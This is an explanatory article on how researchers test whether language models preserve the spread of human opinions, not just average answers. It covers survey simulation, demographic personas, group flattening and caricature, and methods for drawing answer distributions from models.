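# Evaluating whether language models preserve the spread of human answers, not just the average

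## What an average score leaves out

Large language models, which power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions on which people disagree, such as whether a tax is fair, how to comfort a grieving friend, or which novel to read next. Some social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and developers want to know whose views an assistant repeats to its users. Both groups need to compare a model's answers with human ones, and they usually compare averages. But a model can match the average human answer while losing most of the spread, which is how much the answers differ from one another. Researchers study whether models preserve this spread, and for which attributes, such as support for a policy, empathy in advice, or taste in books.

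Suppose people split evenly on each of ten dilemmas, and each dilemma has two options, one more empathetic than the other. A model answers each dilemma many times. It picks the empathetic option every time on five of them and never on the other five.

| | Dilemmas 1–5 | Dilemmas 6–10 | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing the empathetic option | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model answers choosing it | 100% | 0% | 50% |
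| Gap in percentage points | +50 | −50 | 0 |

An evaluation that reports only the average in the last column would show a perfect match, even though the model is 50 points too high on half the dilemmas and 50 points too low on the other half. Pooling all the answers before measuring their spread also hides these errors, because the human answers and the model's answers are each half empathetic and half not. The loss of spread is visible only when the answers are compared separately for each item, meaning each question, scenario or task in the evaluation.

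### Mean, variance, entropy and distribution

The distribution of answers to an item is the share that each option receives. The reference distribution is the human distribution that researchers compare a model with. To calculate a mean, they first assign each option a number, here 1 for the empathetic option and 0 for the other. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. On each dilemma above, every human answer lies 0.5 from the mean, so the human variance is 0.25, compared with zero for the model.

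Entropy measures how evenly answers are divided among the options, regardless of where those options lie on a scale. It is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p is each option's share of the answers. It is zero when everyone agrees and one bit when two options get half each. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) converts entropy into "effective categories", the number of options the answers effectively use. An even split between two options gives two effective categories, and unanimity gives one.

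Variance and entropy can rank the spread of two sets of answers differently. On a five-point scale, a population split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4 and an entropy of one bit. If the same people's answers were spread evenly over all five points, the variance would fall to 2 and the entropy would rise to 2.3 bits. The first set of answers is more polarised, while the second uses more of the scale.

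When a question has only two options, the mean determines the whole distribution, because if 70% of people choose one option, 30% must choose the other. With more than two options, different distributions can have the same mean. For example, if half of a population answers 1 and the other half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the population's mean even though nobody answered 3.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished survey their group ran in Korea in 2010, in which 52 people in their twenties said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. The researchers put the same questions to ten models and also scored two artificial predictors built from the human answers. One predicted the human mean for each promotion for every person. The other used the same distribution for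 every promotion, made by pooling all the human answers.

The exact-mean predictor, which has no spread, had no error on the means by construction, while the pooled predictor was off by 0.58 packs on average. The order reversed when the researchers compared distributions by Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move times how far it must move. The exact-mean predictor scored 2.67 and the pooled one 0.64, where lower is better. None of the ten models beat the pooled predictor. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 1.47, and two did worse than the exact-mean predictor. The promotions changed human purchases only modestly, which favours the pooled predictor because it ignores them, and the strongest models beat both predictors on choice of brand. Still, the results support Moon and colleagues' warning that evaluation by means alone "can be actively misleading".

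### How a model comes to have a distribution

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same survey question, whereas a person usually gives one. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). It calculates how likely each token is to come next, given the text so far. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A researcher can therefore estimate the distribution of a model's answers by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. If the answer is a single letter, the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on give the distribution directly.

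Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) defines a temperature of T as raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If two answers have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. At a temperature close to zero, the model gives the more likely answer almost every time, even if that answer's original probability was only 51%. The model in the ten-dilemma example might therefore have nearly even probabilities on every item and give uniform answers only because of its temperature setting.

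Training also affects how varied a model's answers are. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score responses as human raters would, then adjust the original model to earn higher scores without moving too far from the base model. Both methods make approved responses more likely and others rarer.

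Researchers can also try to vary the answers through persona prompting, in which they ask a model to answer as a described person or member of a described group. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three versions: giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, giving it in a short free-text biography, and telling the model to pretend to be a member of the group, such as a Democrat.

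### Item means, distributions and individuals

Personas raise a further question, which is whether the simulated Democrat, or the simulated 60-year-old from Ohio, gives the answer that the real one gave. Ahn and colleagues split each person's answer into the average human answer to the item and that person's deviation from it. They then define three levels of fidelity:

- Item-mean fidelity: the model's average answer to each item matches the human average.
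- Distributional fidelity: the model's answers to each item also spread around that average as the human answers do, with the same shape.
- Individual fidelity: each simulated person's deviation also matches the deviation of the real person.

Suppose four people answer 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. If a model predicts 3 for each of them, it gets the mean right but the distribution and every individual answer wrong. If it predicts 5, 4, 2 and 1 for the same people in the same order, it gets the mean and the distribution right but still gets every individual answer wrong. More generally, randomly reassigning a perfect set of predictions among the people leaves the mean and distribution unchanged but can make individual predictions wrong. A test of the distribution therefore cannot establish that a model simulates particular people.

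Common accuracy scores don't show whether a model preserves the spread of human answers. If a model predicts the mean answer to each item for everyone, its errors are each person's distance from that mean, which are small where people mostly agree. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) therefore scores simulated respondents separately on closeness to the real answers, whether they rank people in the right order, and spread. When every simulated person is near the human mean, closeness alone doesn't show whether the ranking is right.

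Most studies of simulated respondents test only average answers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on the subject. Of the 52 empirical papers that favoured using simulated respondents, 35 tested only item means (the average answer to each question), 11 went as far as distributions, and 6 tested individual answers. None of those six checked whether its model did better than predicting the item mean for everyone. Ahn and colleagues ran that comparison on four datasets, and the item mean beat the model in all of them.

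Under the strict coding rules, a paper that only displayed human and model histograms side by side counted as testing means, as did one that matched a single answer per person. The reviewers counted 16 critical papers separately, and critics may well look at spread more often. The figures therefore describe only what supporters of simulated respondents have checked, not what the whole field has measured.

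How much checking a study needs depends on its purpose. A company that wants the average rating of a new product only needs the model to match the average human answer (item-mean fidelity). A pollster who wants to know how many people strongly oppose a law needs it to match the distribution of answers, and anyone filling in a particular respondent's missing answers needs it to match that person's answers (individual fidelity).

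### What a model is supposed to preserve

Researchers judge whether a model "preserves" spread by comparing its answers with those of either a human population or the same model before post-training. The second comparison isolates what post-training changed.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions. Each model answered 59 economic questions from a US survey as individual interviewees, and the resulting distributions were compared with those of the real respondents. The post-trained version was further from the human distribution in every case, but the base models were also a poor substitute for people. They beat a flat guess of 25% per option in only 11 of 21 comparisons, measured by total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

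A before-and-after comparison can show that answers have become less varied without showing which views have disappeared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks models through successive stages of training and acknowledges this limit. It notes that a model could drop whole viewpoints while its outputs stay varied, or keep the positions that matter most while its outputs look much less varied.

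A wider spread of answers does not always match human answers more closely. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that high entropy may reflect real disagreement or only the model's uncertainty, and that a narrow distribution is correct where the population largely agrees. If 95% of people give one answer, a model that splits its answers evenly has too much spread. Detecting this error requires human data from a specified population.

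### Origins of the field and three kinds of pluralism

*Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, developed the idea of treating a model as a population of respondents. The researchers wrote first-person backstories from the records of real participants in American surveys and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answer as each of them. They called the result a "silicon sample" and used "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of ideas and attitudes found in different human groups. For the 2016 presidential election, GPT-3's average probability of voting for Donald Trump was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the human respondents. In a further study, the researchers had GPT-3 predict answers to one survey question from answers to eleven others. They expected the overall distributions to match, and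 said they did not evaluate the match for individuals.

Two collections of survey questions then made such comparisons routine. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center polls, and compared nine models with the US public and with 60 demographic groups within it. They meant it as a probe of model behaviour and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, since matching a population's opinions may not be desirable. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. Their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians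 chose it.

With these datasets, researchers could measure disagreement, but it remained an open question what a model should do about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Residents might want a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, or no change.

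- Overton pluralism is the aim that one response presents the range of reasonable views. The model would set out all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model faithfully takes a stated perspective when asked. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would argue consistently from that priority.
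- Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model's answers occur as often as they do in a stated population. If residents divide 50%, 30% and 20%, so would the model's answers over many runs.

Distributional pluralism aims for distributional fidelity, and measures of spread test it more directly than the other two aims. A model can meet or miss those two whether or not it meets this one. A model that lists all three positions in the same words every time has no spread across its answers but still satisfies Overton pluralism. A model that favours one position by default may argue well for another on request, so Dierking and colleagues measure the default and the response to instructions separately. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can meet all three aims at once.

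They also recommend comparing whole distributions of responses for clearly specified groups, where researchers had often compared averages. The group is easy to name for a simulated election survey, but they leave open whose distribution a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match.

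## Choosing the human population, and checking the groups within it

A distribution of human answers describes the people who answered a particular question at a particular time. Wu and Bodhwani divide the possible targets into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups, so they treat a national average and the answers of one age group as different targets even when both come from the same survey. A statement that a model "matches Americans" therefore needs details about which Americans answered and how the pollster counted them.

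Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the sample for one of its surveys on AI. Pew, a US polling organisation, runs a standing panel of randomly selected adults. Between February 17 and 23, 2026, 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members it selected responded, for a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. But the response rate falls to 3% when it includes people who were invited to the panel and never joined, or who later left. Even a random sample can miss people whose opinions differ from those of willing survey-takers.

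Pollsters correct part of this problem with survey weights, which count people from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, but a sample contains 300 of them and 700 people 50 or over. If 60% of the younger respondents and 30% of the older respondents support a policy, the raw figure is 39% and the weighted figure is 45%. A model that gives 39% would match the sample but underestimate support in the country. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) counted every respondent equally, so the target for its models was the people surveyed, not the US public.

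One of the two surveys was a 2019 Pew poll. If opinion has shifted since then, a model that matches today's public will score badly on it.

The model also has to answer the same question that people answered. A "no opinion" option draws some people away from the other options, so leaving it out of the model's prompt changes the question. In cross-national surveys, a translated phrase can be stronger or weaker than the original, and this then causes part of the apparent difference between countries. The language of a prompt also doesn't settle whose answers a model should match. For a question in Spanish, the target could be the public of Mexico or of Spain, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating language and country as interchangeable stand-ins for culture.

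### Representative surveys and crowd workers

Random samples are expensive, so researchers often collect human answers from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Opt-in polls recruit people in a similar way, and research on those polls suggests where crowd samples may go wrong. According to Pew Research Center, opt-in and random-sample polls may agree on questions such as presidential approval among all adults, but opt-in polls have produced false results for young adults and for rare beliefs and behaviours, such as belief in conspiracy theories or support for political violence. Both weaknesses matter when measuring spread, because rare answers form the tails of a distribution and researchers compare age groups, among others.

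Opt-in polls also attract bogus respondents, who answer insincerely, often for the payment. If 10% of a sample pick at random among five options, their answers alone give each option about 2% of the total, even if nobody holds that view. A model that correctly never gives an answer that nobody believes would then look too narrow. These respondents are hard to remove. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods for Pew and found that one, matching respondents to voter records, increased error because it removed valid respondents.

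Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pew notes that some random-sample polls in recent elections were far off because pollsters weighted them badly. Crowd workers are sometimes the right comparison group. For example, if a company wants a model to replace the crowd workers who rate its search results, it should compare the model with those workers.

### How errors in groups cancel out

The distribution for a whole population is a weighted average of the distributions in its groups. Wu and Bodhwani write this as a mixture formula:

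P(y) = Σ w_g P_g(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the population that gives answer y, P_g(y) is the share of group g that gives it, and w_g is the group's share of the population. The formula requires groups that don't overlap and that together include everyone. It works for age bands, but not for "women" and "people over 60", because it would count women over 60 twice.

Because the total is an average, a model can match it while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size and two options, in which the model reverses the groups:

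| | People choosing option A | Model answers choosing option A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, turned the mixture formula into a test that needs no human data. They asked models to answer as a man, as a woman and as an average person when rating the potential harm of various claims. If the average person stands for a population of men and women, that person's mean rating must fall between the men's and the women's.

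The researchers tried six models on four divisive topics, including abortion and illegal immigration, with four wordings of the "average" prompt. Only 12 of the 96 combinations gave results compatible with an average that fell between simulated men and women on at least 80% of claims. Only 19 were compatible with a single fixed ratio of men to women. The test is harsh where simulated men and women nearly agree, because a small random difference then puts the average outside their range. Even so, a researcher who asks a model for the average American's view can't assume that the answer combines the views of the groups the same model simulates.

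### Spread within groups and between them

Errors can cancel out in the variance as well. Let Y be a person's answer, μ_g the mean answer in that person's group, and μ the mean of the whole population. A person's distance from the population mean has two parts, the distance from the group mean and the group mean's own distance from the population mean:

Y − μ = (Y − μ_g) + (μ_g − μ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within a group, μ_g − μ is the same for everyone and the distances Y − μ_g average zero, so the product also averages zero. Averaging the remaining terms over the population gives the law of total variance:

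Var(Y) = Σ w_g σ_g² + Σ w_g (μ_g − μ)²

Here σ_g² is the variance inside group g. Total variance is therefore the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group means.

Consider a question with a five-point scale and two groups of equal size. Both the people and the model have an overall mean of 3:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group means | 2.8 and 3.2 | 2.0 and 4.0 |
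| Variance within groups | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Variance between groups | 0.2² = 0.04 | 1² = 1.00 |
| Total variance | 1.54 | 1.40 |

A common summary is the SD ratio, the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. It is 0.95 for the whole population but only 0.52 inside each group. The overall ratio is close to 1 because two errors offset each other. The model's within-group variance is about a quarter of the human value, while its between-group variance is 25 times the human value. Group membership therefore accounts for 71% of the variance in the model's answers, compared with under 3% in the human answers.

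Researchers call the loss of variety within groups flattening, and the exaggeration of differences between groups caricature. The model in the table does both. Some researchers also use "flattening" to mean that the differences between groups are too small. Wang and colleagues use it this way in their study, and they explain that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) use it to mean portraying a group as more uniform than it is.

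Separate accuracy scores for each group can miss errors in the differences between groups. Suppose 45% of people in one country and 55% in another support a law. A model that gives 50% for both erases the difference, and one that gives 40% and 60% doubles it, yet both models are off by five points in each country. Wu and Bodhwani point to a measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation, which scores how much a model flattens or caricatures differences between countries, alongside the usual accuracy measures.

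### Evidence of flattening and caricature

Wang and colleagues measured differences between groups in the 2019 Pew poll on economic inequality and in a 2023 US survey on national identity and citizenship. They gave their models a real respondent's answers to eight questions, with or without a demographic record of 15 facts such as age, education and religion. The models then gave a probability for each possible answer to another question. The researchers looked at pairs of groups whose real answers clearly differed by at least five percentage points.

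Even with the full record, the median model of the eleven reproduced only 42% of the differences in the Pew poll. In both surveys, the simulated differences were typically about a fifth the size of the human ones. For example, the share who thought the federal government should not prioritise reducing economic inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White ones, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models put atheists higher.

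A conventional regression given the same information did much better, typically recovering 74% of the size of a group difference in the Pew poll and 55% in the other survey. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to other people's answers to the same questions. Still, its results show that the records and earlier answers contained a lot of information about group differences that the language models didn't use.

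Models also make people inside a group look too similar. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated Koreans with a human survey. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with only 4 to 8% for two real people who shared those characteristics.

In 2026 Pew built "digital twins" of its panel members by giving a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asking it to complete new questionnaires as that person. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Pew's overview of the project, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), lists Republicans and Black adults among the groups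 for which the twins were especially error-prone.

Pew and Wang et al. found opposite errors in the differences between groups, even though both gave models a person's demographics and earlier answers. But the two studies used different models and questions, and Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Ratto had three leading models answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. He compared their answers with those from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada, covering seven topics such as health, crime and politics. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

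Ratto also found that a simple baseline, which gives every group the survey's average answer, was more accurate than the models' group-specific answers. This baseline is hard to beat when groups are similar. If 50% of all respondents and 55% of one group support a policy, the average is off by five points for that group, and a model's estimate has to fall between 50% and 60% to do better. The baseline needs a human survey, so it can't replace one, and it removes every difference between groups by design. But its greater accuracy means that, overall, asking the models to answer as particular groups added more error than information.

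### Why the error changes with the topic

One explanation covers both kinds of error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a model's answers stay much closer to what a profile would lead one to expect than the answers of real people with that profile do. Taken to an extreme, this would mean that a model gives every member of a group the group's majority answer. The effect on the gap between two groups would then depend on whether they have the same majority:

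| People answering yes | Human gap | Model answers of yes | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |

In both rows, the spread within each group disappears. When the groups share a majority answer, the difference between them disappears too, and the answer looks universal. When their majorities differ, the gap becomes five times too large. The same tendency could therefore have produced both the almost universal answers and the exaggerated differences that Pew found.

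Models may also be wrong about what is typical of a group, and they rely heavily on the group's label. Wang and colleagues tested this reliance by combining one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic record. Real respondents with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income written in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by the real income of the person who gave the earlier answers.

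Demographic labels predict some answers better than others. With the correct records, the median model in the Pew poll reproduced 76% of group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but 22% of differences in attitudes. Wang and colleagues suggest that income, age and education are a good guide to a person's circumstances, whereas people in the same group can hold very different attitudes. The contrast was clearest for religion, where the typical simulated difference between groups was 63% of the human difference for circumstances and zero for attitudes.

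Ratto's results complicate this account, because the models in that study erased group differences in access to services and other lived experiences. Income may predict whether someone owns shares much better than whether they can get a doctor's appointment.

Party labels may have a particularly strong effect. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had 18 models predict the policy opinions of people in a large US election survey. The models relied heavily on each person's party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. They performed substantially worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. A model that relies mainly on party will give a Black Republican the typical Republican answer, and will tend to exaggerate the gap between parties wherever their typical answers differ.

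Models can also make opposite errors on the same topic. Neumann and colleagues expected men and women to differ in how harmful they found claims about abortion, but to agree on harmless control claims such as "A circle is round." The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rated abortion claims 3.42 points higher for women than for men, but produced a gap of 0.45 points on the control claims. GPT-4 correctly showed no gap on the control claims, but a gap of only 0.07 points on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Checking only divisive questions would have missed GPT-3.5's false gap on the control claims.

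### Correlations between answers

A model can match every group's answers to each question and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes, half supports stricter immigration rules, and the two views are unrelated. Then a quarter of people support both policies, a quarter support neither, and half support just one. If half of a model's simulated people support both policies and the other half support neither, the model matches the population on each question but leaves out everyone who supports just one policy.

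Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked for this kind of error in 28 models. They gave the models demographic personas and compared the models' answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. They measured how much of the variation in answers a single dimension, such as a left-to-right scale, could explain and, more broadly, how strongly all the answers depended on one another. By these measures, the personas' attitudes were substantially more tightly connected than real people's. The personas overemphasised the main dimension and lacked some of the weaker patterns found among people.

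A model can produce this result by relying on demographic labels. If each group in the variance example has the same mean on a second question as on the first, and the two answers are uncorrelated within each group, the correlation between the questions is the between-group variance divided by the total variance. That is 0.04/1.54, or 0.03, for people and 1.00/1.40, or 0.71, for the model. Barrie and Cerina's data fit this explanation, since accounting for demographic traits weakened the connections between attitudes far more in the models than among people.

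How researchers request the answers also matters, because generating several people in one response can further exaggerate the correlations between variables. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, simulated 2,000 people from the European Social Survey, using their demographic profiles and a few examples of other people's real answers. Across 171 pairs of variables, such as trust and income, the average strength of within-country correlations was 0.19 among the real respondents. It was about 0.36 for both models tested when they generated one person at a time. When they generated ten people in a single response, it rose to 0.46 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.60 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

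When a model simulates several people in a single response, it generates each person's answers from text that includes the earlier people's answers. Robinson tested the influence of these earlier answers by supplying answers for nine people and having the model generate a tenth. Robinson kept the nine people's body mass indexes and daily sitting times the same but changed how they were paired. For Qwen, the correlation between index and sitting time among the newly generated people was 0.96 when the supplied people with higher indexes sat for longer, and −0.67 when they sat for less time.

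Generating people in groups of ten made the correlations between variables worse but improved the distributions of individual variables. For Qwen on the European data, the Wasserstein distance, as a share of each variable's range, fell from 0.127 to 0.115. A researcher who checked only one question at a time would therefore have chosen this method.

Models can also make relationships too weak. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), the correlation between skill with numbers and choice in a gambling problem was about 0.28 for people and about 0.11 for an OpenAI model given demographic profiles. Other comparisons in the benchmark produced exaggerated or reversed relationships. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) therefore recommends a separate test of relationships between variables that counts patterns cleaner than those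 in human data as a failure. Such a test requires each respondent's answers to several questions. The General Social Survey provides these, but GlobalOpinionQA reports only national percentages for each question.

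## Getting a distribution of answers out of a model

How closely a model's distribution of answers matches the human one depends heavily on how researchers get it from the model. On one set of survey questions in 2024, GPT-4 came fairly close to the human distribution when it wrote out percentages, but its token probabilities were further from that distribution than a uniform guess. From one answer to the next, a method may change the random draw of a token, the earlier answers in the text, the person described in the prompt, or the model itself.

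### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

When the options are labelled with letters, a researcher can read off each letter's probability as the next token and divide it by the total for all the letters. This involves no random draws, so a single run is enough.

The division can hide how the model would respond. Suppose the letter A has a probability of 8% and B has 2%, while the other 90% belongs to words that begin a refusal or a full sentence. The calculation gives an 80–20 split between two answers that the model would rarely give. Some providers also report only the most likely tokens, 20 in OpenAI's case, so an unpopular option may get no probability (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025, *Survey Response Generation*).

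Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, cause a different problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that the reasoning may determine the answer before the model reaches the answer token. The probabilities at that token describe only one run, and another run might produce a different option.

Token probabilities are also hard to use when an answer can be worded in several ways. A model may divide its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", and a researcher has to add the two together. For open-ended questions, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tries two solutions. One multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each answer on a fixed list and ignores all other answers. The other generates 100 answers and groups those that mean the same thing, such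 as "umbrella" and "parasol".

Counting the answers from many separate runs of the same prompt avoids some of these difficulties. It works for reasoning models, free text and models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The runs differ only in their random draws of tokens, and no run has any information about the others, so the counts match the spread of human answers only if the model gives each answer the right probability in every run.

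Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If the choices were perfectly even, an attacker who targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate runs, the attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini-3.5 Flash, which almost never inspected one of the servers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports similar failures in other models. When each draw came from a separate run, 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests. In a task that called for human heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the models' answers had a standard deviation of only 1 to 6 cm.

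### Sequences and verbalised distributions

A researcher can instead ask for many answers in one response, such as a string of 30 letters. Earlier answers then influence later ones, as in Robinson's experiment with ten simulated people per response, so the model can correct an imbalance as it goes. When Gu and colleagues put all of Gemini-2.5-Pro's earlier draws into the prompt, its random digits became reasonably evenly distributed. But the model tended to avoid digits it had just produced, while independent draws often repeat. Thirty letters from one response are therefore not equivalent to answers from 30 separate respondents, even if each option has the right share.

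In a verbalised distribution, the model writes a percentage for each option, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%", to estimate how a population would answer. This method does not require repeated sampling. The percentages may not match how often the same model chooses each option when it is repeatedly asked to pick one.

### The 2024 comparison

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the three ways of getting a distribution from the same models. The first test asked the model to simulate flipping a biased coin. The prompt stated the probability of heads, so the model did not have to guess anything about people. The token probabilities of "H" and "T" were still far from the stated values, while sequences of 30 flips and verbalised distributions were much closer.

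They then ran the comparison on three datasets:

- 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White Americans.
- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagreed strongly.
- A new set of book preferences, for which 346 crowd workers read summaries of some of 235 books chosen by *The New York Times* and rated how likely they were to read each one, on a four-point scale.

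The researchers told the models which group to simulate, and in some runs also showed them the group's real answers to five other questions. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged across all three datasets. Lower is better.

| | Verbalised distribution | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
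| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess scored 0.363, where lower is better. Every model beat that score with percentages and with sequences, but every model tested on token probabilities did worse. The token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. Putting all the probability on the most common human answer, the extreme form of this error, scored 0.712.

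Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", measured as the percentage increase in error from the verbalised distribution to the sequence. It was 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude Opus. Part of this gap comes from the small number of draws, because even 30 perfect draws from the human distribution would score 0.115 on average. The gap is much larger in the comparison with token probabilities, which doesn't have this problem.

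The verbalised distributions were good only by comparison. On OpinionQA and the books, crowd workers who guessed how each group would answer scored 0.250, and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues comment that nobody would base a survey's results on participants' guesses about other people. The models also stereotyped Democrats in the book data. Simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real ones, and the error shrank when the models saw real answers to similar questions. The human distributions for books are themselves rough estimates, because each group gave only about 18 ratings per book.

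### Why knowing a distribution is not enough to sample from it

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) explains the gap by distinguishing three tasks that call for different probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text about coin flips should reproduce how often people write "heads", which may be more than 60%. A model that estimates the coin's bias should write "60%". A model that predicts the next flip should always say heads, which makes it right 60% of the time. Saying heads only 60% of the time would make it right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

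Post-training rewards good individual responses, so it favours repeating the most likely answer. A model asked to answer as a Democrat then gives the most common Democratic answer nearly every time, even if it can state that only 60% of Democrats would give it. Gu and colleagues' results fit this account. When asked for a random digit, the post-trained Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

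Later experiments found the same gap. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tested coins with eleven different biases. A model could recognise a coin's bias from 100 genuine flips, but the flips it generated leaned consistently towards one side. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it assigned heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better across a range of unfamiliar distributions. The best change to the prompt or the sampling procedure removed only 19% of the error, because such changes don't correct the model's faulty probabilities.

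The gap also persists in much more capable models. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, compared verbalised distributions with repeated simulation on nine tasks drawn from economic games and a personality survey. In one-round games about dividing, investing or contributing money, the average Wasserstein distance from human choices fell sharply when models described the population:

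| | Repeated simulation | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |

Verbalised distributions aren't always the most accurate. When the simulation prompt included a player's moves in earlier rounds, GPT-4.1 scored 6.9 by simulation and 9.6 by describing the population (lower is better), probably because real differences between players made the simulated answers more varied. Models trained on human behaviour also tended to do better at simulation. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second of all the models at simulating distributions and last at describing them. Token probabilities can also do well after a correction fitted to human answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), corrected token probabilities from small Llama models gave the closest match in 10 of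 24 settings.

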